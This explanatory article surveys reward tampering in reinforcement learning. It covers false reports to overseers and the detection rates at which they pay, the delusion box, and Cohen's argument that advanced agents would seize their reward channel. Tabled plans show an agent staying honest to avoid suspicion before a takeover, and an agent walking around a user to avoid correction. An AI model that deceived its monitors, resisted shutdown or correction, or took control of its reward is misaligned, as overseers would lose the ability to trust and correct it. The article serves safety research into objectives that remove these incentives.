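# Reward tampering and the choice between deceiving an overseer and learning honestly

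## The choice between lying and learning

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, so that the reward no longer reflects how well it does the task its designers set. The term comes from research on the safety of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score, the reward. Often an overseer, which can be a person or another program, determines that score by judging the agent's behaviour.

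Overseers seldom see everything. If a coding agent reports that all the tests pass, and the overseer believes it without checking, the agent gets the same reward whether or not they pass. An agent that cannot yet do the work can therefore get a good score either by learning to do it or by lying, which here means causing the overseer to believe or report something false. (Formal definitions of deception require more than this, and they become important when the overseer sees only part of what happens.) Which option yields more reward is largely a matter of arithmetic, once a few terms are defined.

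### Rewards, policies and returns

An agent is the program that makes the choices, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state (in chess, the position on the board) and the agent takes an action (a move). The environment then enters a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. In chess this could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move before the end. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one game or one task, often with later rewards discounted. Chance usually plays a part, so researchers compare policies by expected return, the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

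Training changes the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. Only the reward connects this procedure to the designers' purpose, so how well training serves that purpose depends on how well the reward measures it. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the observed reward from the intended reward. The observed reward, R(Sₜ; Θₜ), is the number the agent receives at time t, where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ is the reward function's settings at that time. The intended reward, R(Sₜ; Θ*), is the number the agent would receive for the same state under Θ*, the settings that measure what the designers want.

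Their running example is a small grid on which the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks, so each diamond should count +1 and each rock −1. But the grid also contains two tiles that flip these values when the agent steps on them. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it observes a reward of 3, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

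### Loopholes and tampering

Observed and intended reward can also differ when the reward process stays exactly as its designers built it. Hasegawa-Johnson gives two examples in *Reward Hacking*, a set of university lecture slides. In the first, programmers wanted an agent to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, but the agent flipped the red brick upside down. In the second, an agent learning pinball got the ball to a scoring switch and then nudged the table forever to keep the ball passing over it.

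Everitt and Hutter call this reward gaming, and keep the term reward tampering for behaviour that modifies the process. They count both as reward hacking, which means getting reward without doing the intended task. *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a paper about training language models on human feedback, instead uses "reward hacking" only for exploiting loopholes, such as giving wordy or flattering answers that score well, and treats reward tampering as separate. The wider sense is more convenient, because some behaviour is hard to classify as either gaming or tampering.

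An agent can tamper with the process in three places. It tampers with the reward function when it alters the rule that turns states into rewards. The tiles on the grid are a toy version of this, and a more capable agent might hack the program that computes its score.

An agent tampers with the input when it feeds false information to the rule that computes its reward, without changing the rule itself. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that glues a picture in front of its camera so that the task looks finished. They also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and so stops driving.

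Tampering with feedback becomes possible when designers train the reward function on people's judgements as the agent goes along. They have a good reason to do so, since it closes loopholes: when the agent finds a strategy that scores well and helps no one, the user can mark it down. But now the agent can gain by keeping the user from giving feedback while it goes on exploiting a flaw, or by manipulating the user into approving of something useless. (A later revision of Everitt and Hutter's paper files this under tampering with the reward function, since corrupted feedback ends up as a corrupted function. Hence some authors count two types and others three.)

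In all of these cases, tampering is an instrumental goal, which the agent pursues because it raises reward and not for its own sake. Feedback can also go wrong without any such goal. *Alignment Tampering* describes how training on human feedback can reinforce a bias, such as promoting a brand, when the biased answers also tend to have qualities people like. This can happen even if the model is unaware that it is in training.

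What counts as tampering depends on what the designers meant to allow. A robot that turns its head changes the relation between the world and its camera image, and nobody minds. A photograph taped over its lens changes that relation too. Everitt and Hutter posit an intended range of variation and count only changes beyond it as tampering. A list of states, actions and rewards alone therefore can't determine whether an agent has tampered. It also follows, as they acknowledge, that input tampering can equally well count as a kind of gaming, because the reward function itself stays as written.

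A false report to an overseer fits best under input tampering, because the overseer applies the right standard to the wrong information. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on whether neural networks can learn and preserve care for others, classifies both a falsified report and a hidden observation this way. If the designers then train a reward function on the overseer's verdict, the lie also corrupts the feedback.

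### Two meanings of honest learning

The alternative to lying is honest learning, and papers on the subject have two quite different things in mind.

"Learning honestly" sometimes means learning to do the task. The goal is fixed, but the agent lacks the skill or the willingness to spend effort. The dishonest alternative is to fake the result. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models this choice with an agent that, on each task, can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and hide it, or report that the task is impossible.

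Learning can also mean finding out what the overseer wants, where the dishonest alternative is to steer the overseer's answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to follow. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so it yields a reward of 10, while medicine yields 1. Suppose the child knows that the mother would answer "banker" and the father would answer "doctor". A reward-maximising child then asks the mother. It learns nothing by asking, because it already knew both answers, and in effect it chooses its own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

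Suppose instead that the parents always agree, and that the child thinks "banker" and "doctor" equally likely. Asking either parent has an expected value of (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, so the child has no reason to prefer one parent, and it learns something from the answer. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift its expected outcome, as they can when the parents disagree and the child knows how they disagree.

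Nobody in this family says anything false, so a monitor that looked for false statements would not catch the child picking its own goal. The two meanings are worth keeping apart because better detection of faked results does not stop an agent from influencing its goal through the questions it chooses. An agent with a fixed reward function has nothing to ask about its goal, but it may still fake its results. The two problems can also be closely related. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password and earns reward, indirectly, when the user enters it correctly, which gives the algorithm a motive to tell the user the password.

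### When a false report pays

Learning to do the task is the easier case to put into numbers. Suppose success earns a reward of 1. Honest work succeeds with probability p = 0.9 and costs e = 0.3 in effort whether it succeeds or not. ("Effort" can stand for time, computation, or anything else that the training objective charges for.) Honest work is then worth

p − e = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

A false report costs k = 0.05 to produce. A monitor, meaning a person or program that inspects the agent's behaviour for violations, detects it with probability d. If the monitor misses it, the agent gets the full reward of 1. If the monitor catches it, the agent forfeits the reward and pays a fine φ, measured in the same units. The false report is therefore worth

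(1 − d) × 1 − d × φ − k = 1 − d(1 + φ) − k.

This assumes that the monitor never accuses honest work. Setting the two values equal and solving for d gives the break-even detection probability:

d* = (1 − k − (p − e)) / (1 + φ) = 0.35 / (1 + φ).

The break-even point d* is 0.35 with no fine and 0.175 with a fine equal to the reward (φ = 1). The false report has a higher expected value than honest work only below this point.

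| Detection probability d | False report, no fine | False report, φ = 1 | Honest work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.175 | 0.775 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.60 |

The break-even point also depends on how good the agent is at the task. If honest work succeeds only half the time (p = 0.5), it is worth 0.2, and without a fine the monitor has to catch 75% of false reports to make honesty the better choice. At p = 0.9, it has to catch only 35%. So an agent has most to gain from faking when it is still bad at the task, which is likely to be early in training. If it settles on faking then, it may never get the practice that would have raised p.

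The economist Gary Becker used the same kind of calculation in 1968, when he treated a crime as a gamble. FindLaw gives his formula for the offender's expected utility as P·U(Y − f) + (1 − P)·U(Y), where P is the offender's estimate of the chance of capture and conviction, Y is the gain, and f is the monetary equivalent of the punishment. Substituting P = d, Y = 1 − k and f = 1 + φ, and setting utility equal to the amount, gives the value of the false report above. Setting utility equal to the amount is doubtful for people, who may dread a loss more than they value an equal gain, but it suits a standard reinforcement learner, whose objective is the expected sum of rewards.

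Hochberg's payoff for cheating under a penalty has the same form, 1 − d − k, and he also considers adding a fine. Honest work pays slightly more in his model than in the one here. His agent assigns probability w to the task being unsolvable and gives up at no cost if it is, so honest work pays (1 − w)(1 − e), which is 0.63 when w = 0.1 and e = 0.3. This lowers the break-even point without a fine from 0.35 to 0.32.

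### Expected value and dominance

At d = 0.1 with no fine, the false report is worth 0.85 and honest work is worth 0.6, but this does not mean that lying dominates honesty. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. The cases here depend on whether honest work would succeed if the agent tried it and whether the monitor would catch a false report if the agent made one.

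| | Work would succeed, monitor would miss a lie | Work would succeed, monitor would catch a lie | Work would fail, monitor would miss a lie | Work would fail, monitor would catch a lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest work | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| False report, no fine | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| False report, φ = 1 | 0.95 | −1.05 | 0.95 | −1.05 |

Without a fine, the false report does better in three columns and worse in one, where the work would succeed and the monitor would catch the lie. As long as that case is possible, lying does not dominate. This holds even at d = 0.01, where the false report is worth 0.94.

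Lying dominates honest work only if the monitor never catches lies or honest work never succeeds. On a task that honest work cannot solve, a false report that carries no fine beats honest effort even against a perfect monitor, because neither then earns a reward and the report takes less effort. It does not dominate giving up immediately, which takes no effort, unless the monitor never catches lies. A fine of 1 removes the dominance over honest work whenever detection is possible, since a detected lie then scores −1.05 and failed work scores −0.30.

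Decision theorists also use a weaker relation, stochastic dominance, which compares the chances of reaching each level of payoff and ignores the individual cases. Without a fine, the false report stochastically dominates honest work as long as d is at most 0.1. With a fine above 0.25, it does so only if d is zero.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, a well-formed decision problem requires that the agent not believe it can causally influence which state obtains. Labelling the columns "the overseer pays" and "the overseer does not pay" breaks this rule, because payment depends on what the agent does. In either column an unfined false report costs 0.05 and honest work costs 0.30, so lying would appear to dominate at every detection probability, even at 0.99, where its expected value is −0.04. A related problem arises if the agent can spend effort on concealment. The monitor's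 chance of catching a lie then depends on which lie the agent tells, so a concealed lie needs its own row and cases.

The distinction between dominance and higher expected value matters because an overseer has some control over d, φ and p, and a change in any of them can remove lying's advantage in expected value. If lying dominated, no estimate of the detection probability could change the choice.

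### What "optimal" leaves open

Below the break-even point, lying is the optimal policy for the actions and rewards in the example, but a trained system may not learn it. Most interesting tasks can't feasibly be solved exactly, so training finds approximate solutions. Training also reinforces only behaviour that the agent tries, so an agent that never makes a false report is never rewarded for one. In some of Hochberg's simulations, a form of cheating that earned more reward but was very rare at the start had not spread by the end of training.

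Everitt and Hutter take a similar view of their own method, which infers an agent's incentives from causal influence diagrams (graphs of what its actions can affect). They treat incentives as a guide to behaviour in the limit of increasing capability, and note that in practice behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, data and random seed. Whether trained models pursue reward at all is a separate, disputed empirical question. Training can also miss the optimum in the other direction. A system that learned to lie while detection was rare may keep lying after d passes the break-even point if it hardly ever tries anything else.

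## Why a capable reward maximiser would tamper

An agent can earn reward without doing the work by giving a false report, but one with more skill and access could take over the process that produces the reward. Several theorists have argued that any reward maximiser able to plan such a takeover would carry it out. They reason about ideal or very capable agents, so here too training may never find the optimal plan. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, defend reasoning about ideal agents, arguing that any intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to the ideal.

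### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an extremely intelligent agent would do if it could choose its own observations. They gave it an imaginary device called a delusion box, which runs a program the agent writes. Each observation from the world passes through this program before it reaches the agent. The agent therefore observes oₜ = dₜ(oᵉₜ), where oᵉₜ is the observation the world produced and dₜ is the agent's program. At first the program passes everything on unchanged. The box stands for any control an agent might gain over its inputs, for instance by reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

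They compared four agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful for working out what a goal leads to when intelligence is not the limit. The four agents differ mainly in what counts as utility.

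For the reinforcement-learning agent, utility is the reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It programs the box to replace that number with 1. The agent may not be certain that the box exists, so Ring and Orseau worked out how confident it has to be. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Relying on the box is worth at least P × 1. Ignoring the box is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, on the generous assumption that a world without a box pays full reward. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

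P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

That is 71% for r̄ = 0.6 and 91% for r̄ = 0.9. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but prevents it only if the agent already expects the maximum reward.

The goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations match its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If it can write matching observations in 3 steps and the real task would take 10, it uses the box when P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly, so it has the box output something monotonous. The knowledge-seeking agent gets utility by ruling out possible environments. Observations it writes itself give it no information about the outside world, so it has no lasting use for the box.

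Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. It behaves as designed, but an agent that does whatever is most informative is little use to someone who wants it to push diamonds into a goal area. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a reply to their paper, instead defines utility on the agent's learned model of the world, which requires that model to be accurate.

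So far the agents have nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code inside the environment, where something might alter it. They also define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In the simple case they analyse, the code can only change into a simpleton that makes the box output 0. A reinforcement learner with intact code uses the box to set its reward to 1, and the simpleton gets 0. The learner's reward therefore always equals the survival agent's utility, so the optimal versions of the two agents behave identically, and the task the designers meant to reward has no effect on what the learner does.

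The reinforcement learner can also stay alert to danger, because it needs to overwrite only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation unchanged. The goal-seeking agent generally has to replace everything it observes, so Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and use the box only after finding one.

Their arguments are partly informal, and the result about survival covers a special case. But others have reached similar conclusions. *Delusion Box*, a wiki entry on the idea, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) reviewed arguments that such agents would seek arbitrary power for the same purpose. However, the delusion-box argument assumes that the agent already thinks the box probably exists, and does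 not explain how an agent that has always earned its reward honestly would come to think so.

### Two explanations for the same rewards

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) fills that gap with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. This setup removes the problem of measuring what people want, so anything that still goes wrong has another cause.

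The agent has to learn what its reward depends on, and two hypotheses fit its experience equally well. The world hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the display, and the signal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models. As long as nothing comes between the display and the camera, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data collected under those conditions can show which is correct.

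An experiment can distinguish the world hypothesis from the signal hypothesis. Suppose the display reads 0.6 and the agent holds a sheet of paper marked 1 in front of the camera. The world hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the signal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because its program treats whatever the camera delivers as the reward. This experiment can refute the world hypothesis, but no observation can refute the signal hypothesis, which holds that reward comes from the signal itself. From then on, the plan with the highest expected reward is to keep a 1 in front of the camera and stop anyone from removing it.

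Cohen sets out the argument's six assumptions in the follow-up essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and goes through them in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. All six concern very capable agents that plan over the long term in an environment they have to learn.

| Assumption | Cohen's reason for it | Where it can fail |
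| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human | On unfamiliar tasks, an agent has to work out as it goes along what produces reward | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can handle |
| 2. The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on the result | It is hard to act very competently without choosing well what to find out | Agents built to be pessimistic, or to stay close to human behaviour |
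| 3. The agent has no large built-in bias against the signal hypothesis | An agent that must model cameras and computers anyway can represent this hypothesis at little extra cost | Agents whose whole world is something like a chessboard |
| 4. A test is possible, and cheap on both hypotheses | A brilliant agent with many actions available can usually find a cheap one | Short planning horizons, or agents that no longer see their rewards |
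| 5. Lasting control of the reward is probably possible, given enough available actions | No theoretical argument seems to rule it out | Physical containment of the agent together with its operator |
| 6. A very advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent in any game it is possible to win | This is close to what "very advanced" means | Only if nobody ever builds such an agent |

The assumptions about bias and the cost of testing matter most, because without them an agent that has behaved well so far has no reason to try the experiment. The last two assumptions determine how far the tampering goes. The middle assumptions also look weakest by Cohen's own credences, which he deliberately biases towards optimism. He gives a 40% chance that assumption 2 fails for at least 40% of the advanced agents that incautious developers run, a 25% chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35% of them, and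 a 30% chance that assumption 4 fails for at least 30%. He gives a 5% chance that assumption 6 fails for at least 1%.

Tampering that starts with a sheet of paper could become catastrophic because a maximiser keeps trying to improve its odds, even when it already expects full reward for a very long time. In the interview, Cohen imagines an agent cutting the risk of missing maximal reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. Defending the camera against human interference, or even a comet, would then be worth any amount of energy, including energy people need to grow food, because the objective does not penalise energy use.

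### When the experiment is worth running

A little arithmetic shows how the argument depends on its premises. Suppose honest work brings a reward of r = 0.6 per step, successful tampering brings 1, and N steps remain. The agent assigns probability q to the signal hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, testing it gains 1 − r on every step. If it is false, the agent loses an amount c and goes back to work. The test has a positive expected value when

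q(1 − r)N > (1 − q)c.

If the test takes one step, then c = 0.6. An agent that is 99% confident in the world hypothesis (q = 0.01) should run the test if it has at least 149 steps left. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is 4 and the expected loss is about 0.6. The test can therefore be worth running even if the agent thinks the signal hypothesis is unlikely, as long as it has enough steps left.

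Each term in the inequality suggests a way to avoid tampering. A myopic agent, one that cares only about the next few rewards, has a small N. With five steps left, it should test only if q is above 23%. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently myopic agent should not tamper in the way he describes, but he expects many developers to want agents that plan over the long term. Myopia also doesn't remove the incentive to make ordinary false reports, which increase reward within a single period.

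Raising c helps too. If the test forfeits as much reward as 100 steps of honest work would bring (c = 60), the agent with q = 0.01 needs more than 14,850 steps to justify it. Cohen replies that relying on a high c assumes that no test with a low c is available to the agent, and that human operators are unlikely to block all such tests.

In an appendix to the essay, Cohen concedes that the original argument also needed to assume that the agent can arrange a test, although he notes that one can treat an impossible test as one requiring infinite resources. An agent that knows it has stopped seeing its rewards cannot learn which of the two hypotheses is true, so the rational course is to maximise a weighted average of them. A capable enough agent would put a 1 in front of the camera and devote vast resources both to protecting it and to improving the world. This outcome is much better than the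 original one, though it still includes tampering.

The only remaining way to avoid this conclusion is for q to be small. If q is one in a billion, the agent would need about 1.5 billion steps to justify a test that takes only one. Cohen thinks a chess program is in this position, because the hypothesis that the world is a chessboard and reward comes from winning is far simpler than the hypothesis that the world is Earth, where a computer simulates a chessboard and a memory cell records the result. A designer could therefore try to keep agents in toy worlds whose solutions are useful outside them. Cohen argues that a very advanced agent could find such toy problems better than its designers could, so people with real-world goals will have little reason to confine it to one.

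One of the hosts of Hear This Idea proposed a more direct method, which is to put paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that these rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the message has to reach the agent through some physical channel, such as a button. The signal hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which also fits the new data. But this hypothesis is slightly more complicated, and he allows that enough changes of this kind might produce the large bias that defeats his argument. He would like people to investigate this. It seems to me the most promising of the replies to pursue, because it attacks the premise his argument depends on most.

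### Good behaviour as part of the plan

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to agents that have never had a chance to tamper. They compare such an agent to a bear cub that a trainer rewards with fish. The cub learns tricks, but once it has grown into a grizzly strong enough to take the fish out of the trainer's hands, it no longer has a reason to perform them.

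Each of a computer agent's past successes ended with a high value in some memory location. An agent that understands how its training works could infer that it only needs to write a high value there itself. It could then get the maximum reward at every step, even when it cannot do what people ask. Bengio and colleagues call this the "uniquely correct" way for the agent to generalise from its training.

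That is too strong if it refers to the training data alone, since the world hypothesis fits those data equally well. Their claim that tampering is optimal relies on the 2022 paper (Michael Cohen is an author of both), so it also depends on that paper's assumptions. Their version does suggest a way around the missing test. A trained agent may receive no more rewards after deployment, which would leave it unable to experiment, but it might still use its knowledge of computing to work out where its past rewards came from.

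Their main addition is that the prospect of tampering later gives the agent a reason to preserve itself and deceive its operators now. Tampering yields the most reward if it lasts, and operators who notice it will probably switch the agent off. The agent therefore does better to wait until they can no longer stop it. Until then, it needs to keep running without making them suspicious. Bengio and colleagues describe one scenario, which they call speculative, in which the agent does its assigned work before a takeover only to avoid raising suspicion.

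We can extend the false-report example, in which honest work was worth 0.6 and a false report was worth 0.85 when the monitor caught one lie in ten and imposed no fine. The extended example has a second period, and the operators switch the agent off for good if they catch it. In the second period, the agent can try to seize control of its reward. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and is worth 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent could also try in the first period, when it is weaker and succeeds with probability 0.3. Success at that point brings an extra reward of 1 for the first period.

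| Plan | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work honestly, then tamper | 0.60 | 0.9 × 10 = 9.00 | 9.60 |
| Make a false report, then tamper | 0.85 | 0.9 × 9.00 = 8.10 | 8.95 |
| Tamper at once | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.3 × 10 = 3.00 | 3.30 |
| Make a false report in both periods | 0.85 | 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77 | 1.62 |
| Work honestly, then make a false report | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Work honestly in both periods | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

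The best plan begins with honest work, even though a false report would earn 0.25 more in the first period. Lying carries a 10% risk of losing a second period worth 9, an expected loss of 0.9. If the agent could not tamper, the second period would be worth at most 0.85, the expected loss would be at most 0.085, and the agent would lie in the first period. Honesty in the first period is the better choice whenever the second is worth more than 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5.

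In this example, the prospect of tampering makes the agent more honest for a while. It also makes survival more valuable. An extra 5% risk of shutdown between the periods lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.45 if it plans to tamper, and by about 0.04 if it can only lie.

Honest work in the first period does not help the overseer distinguish an agent that would never tamper from one that is waiting to tamper. Suppose the overseer starts out 80% confident that the agent would never tamper, and assigns 10% to an agent that is waiting to tamper and 10% to one that lies whenever lying would immediately increase its reward. A thorough check then confirms that all the work in the first period was honest, which rules out the third kind of agent. The probability that the agent would never tamper rises to 89%, but the probability that it is waiting also rises, from 10% to 11%. The odds between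 those two are still eight to one, because both would have produced the same record. Searching for false statements would not help either, since every report in the first period was true.

Protecting the reward process can make the agent behave worse at the start. If an attempt to tamper in the second period succeeds less than 25% of the time, it is worth less than 2.5, and the agent goes back to making a false report in the first period. However, a monitor has some chance of catching the false report.

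### Survival, rivals and weaker agents

Gallow disputes the claim that capable agents would generally act to preserve themselves. As Clark (2026) reports in *The Veto Variable*, Gallow argues that if an agent's desires were picked at random, we should give no better than even odds that it would choose to promote its own survival. Clark replies that the incentive does not depend on desires being random. If an agent needs to operate for some time to achieve its goal, it will achieve less of that goal if it is switched off early. A long-term reward maximiser has a goal of this kind, so the reply seems right for this case.

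But Clark concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". In the example above, the size came from an assumed prize of 10. Clark's argument also does not apply to agents that treat human intervention as useful information about their goal or as a correction of their own mistakes.

The hosts of Hear This Idea asked why an agent would take over the world when it could just edit the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen answered that the agent would also have to secure the computer, because the operators would notice the edit and might switch the computer off the next day.

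They also asked whether other capable agents could keep it in check. Cohen thinks that overseers which are also reward maximisers would tamper if they could, so a more advanced agent could offer them maximal reward in exchange for not interfering. Giving two agents directly opposed goals might prevent such a deal, but he expects the balance to collapse as soon as one gains an advantage, for instance by winning the trust of the humans they both talk to. He compares this to two people shooting basketballs at the same hoop, whose shots would have to knock each other away every time, though he admits he has no real justification for the comparison. This part of the case rests on an intuition about how contests go and is much less developed than the argument about the two hypotheses.

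Cohen doubts that his argument extends to agents that cannot take over. Operators would shut them down for anything that looked bad, so early tampering would be a poor long-term plan. However, Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can already tamper with their reward in weak ways in engineered scenarios. By Cohen's argument, a patient planner would have waited, so this behaviour could come from an agent that has a short horizon, does not expect a penalty, or is not aiming at reward at all.

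## Objectives under which tampering gains nothing

The arguments that a capable agent would tamper rest on the assumption that it maximises the rewards it will actually receive. Some researchers regard the incentive to tamper as a defect of this objective, which designers can replace. They look for objectives under which an agent gains nothing by tampering, even if it knows how and nothing prevents it.

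A designer could instead isolate or encrypt the reward function. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most such defences. An objective that gives the agent no reason to tamper would not depend on the agent being unable to do so.

### Causal influence diagrams

An objective gives an agent no reason to tamper only if no route exists by which tampering could raise its value. A causal influence diagram shows the possible routes as a graph. Square decision nodes represent the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes represent the quantities whose sum it maximises, and round chance nodes represent everything else. A solid arrow into a chance or utility node means direct causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means the agent can observe the node at the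 arrow's start when it decides.

If an agent can change its own reward function, its first action A₁ can affect the reward R₂ through two paths. The designers want the agent to earn reward through the action's effect on the next state S₂ (A₁ → S₂ → R₂). Tampering is the other path, in which the action changes the reward function's settings Θ₂ (A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂).

An agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility node. The agent cannot affect a variable that its decisions do not lead to, and it gains nothing by affecting one that does not lead to its utility. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that a single-decision diagram is compatible with a control incentive on X if and only if such a path runs through X.

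A diagram that is compatible with an incentive does not prove that the incentive exists. An arrow from Θ₂ to R₂ means that the reward can depend on the settings, but the actual numbers determine whether it does. If the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, for example, the tampering path is still there, but the agent gains nothing by using it. A diagram can still rule out an incentive, whatever the numbers and however capable the agent.

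If every path from X to a utility node passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence X is to make it more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) distinguishes this incentive from direct control using the example of a fitness tracker. The agent has an incentive to intervene on the step count and the tracker's firmware for information, and on physical activity for direct control.

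These conclusions depend on the causal diagram having the right arrows. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that two diagrams can imply the same probabilities under every policy, although only the one that matches the real causal structure gives the right incentives. A diagram that fits the data can therefore still be wrong about incentives. If designers overlook a security hole that lets the agent's actions affect the program computing its reward, their diagram will lack an arrow, and they will wrongly conclude that the agent has no incentive to tamper.

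*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) extends the method from incentives to intentions. It defines intention and proves that intention shares graphical criteria with control incentives, so a diagram can also show that an agent did not cause something intentionally.

### Scoring the future with today's reward function

The rocks-and-diamonds grid shows the effect a change of objective can have. In the 2021 revision of their paper, written with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, Everitt and Hutter give the agent a faulty initial reward function, with +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. A user stands on the agent's direct route. If the agent crosses the user's tile, the user corrects the values to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The grid contains one diamond and two rocks, and it still has the two tiles that flip the values.

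A standard agent at time k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over later times t, so its reward at each time depends on the settings in force then. Under Everitt and Hutter's first remedy, the agent instead maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), scoring every future state with the reward function it has at time k. They call this current-RF optimisation (RF for reward function) and trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

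The table compares three plans by the reward that each brings per time step once the objects are in place.

| Plan | Scored by the function in force at the time | Scored by today's function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip the diamond value to +1 and gather everything | 1 + 2 = 3 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Leave the settings alone and gather the two rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Cross the user's tile, then gather only the diamond | 1 | −1 |

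The standard agent uses the middle column, so it tampers. The redesigned agent uses the last column, where flipping the diamond value gains nothing because the function used for scoring still counts a diamond as −1. In the diagram, the present settings lead directly to the agent's utility, and the later settings no longer do. The present settings were fixed before the agent acted, so no path leads from its action to them.

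But today's reward function is wrong, and the designers want the user to correct it. Whether the agent allows this depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. A corrected agent will pursue diamonds, which today's function penalises. An agent that takes this change into account scores a visit to the user at −1, so it avoids correction by walking around the user and gathers rocks, for an intended reward of −2.

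Everitt and Hutter also describe an agent that ignores such changes and plans as if it will always pursue its current goal. It calculates that crossing the user's tile and then gathering rocks is worth 2, the same as avoiding the user, and the tile is on its way. So it crosses the tile, the user corrects its settings, and from then on it goes for the diamond, which gives an intended reward of 1.

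The agent that plans around changes still tampers by the paper's definition, which counts walking around the user as a violation. Current-RF optimisation alone removes the incentive to rewrite the reward function but can leave an incentive to preserve it. That incentive is useful if the function is right and someone might damage it by accident, but harmful if the function is wrong. Everitt and Hutter let the designer choose whether the agent plans around changes or ignores them. They also cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values each action as if the best known actions will follow, may naturally ignore changes, while some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may plan around them.

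Ignoring changes has drawbacks. The agent may push rocks into the goal area for a while and then have to push them out again. It also neither seeks nor resists correction, so it would have no reason to detour to a user who stood far from its route. An agent that treats feedback as evidence about its goal would go to the user first, but such agents have other problems.

The result for the agent that ignores changes requires two assumptions. The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states of the world but not its own future settings. For an agent that plans around changes, the result also requires that the settings carry no information about how the world will develop. These assumptions can easily fail. If others can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that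 it will cooperate. And if a user's reaction to a change reveals something useful, an agent that plans around changes may change the settings to see the reaction.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on an earlier version of the grid, in which the reward function correctly favoured diamonds at first but the agent could change it by pushing a word. The standard agent soon learned to push the word and collect rocks. The current-RF agent did not tamper, and it received less observed reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. It learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds would end up in the goal area, and pursued whichever the current reward function favoured, so it could still switch to rocks if it pushed the word by accident.

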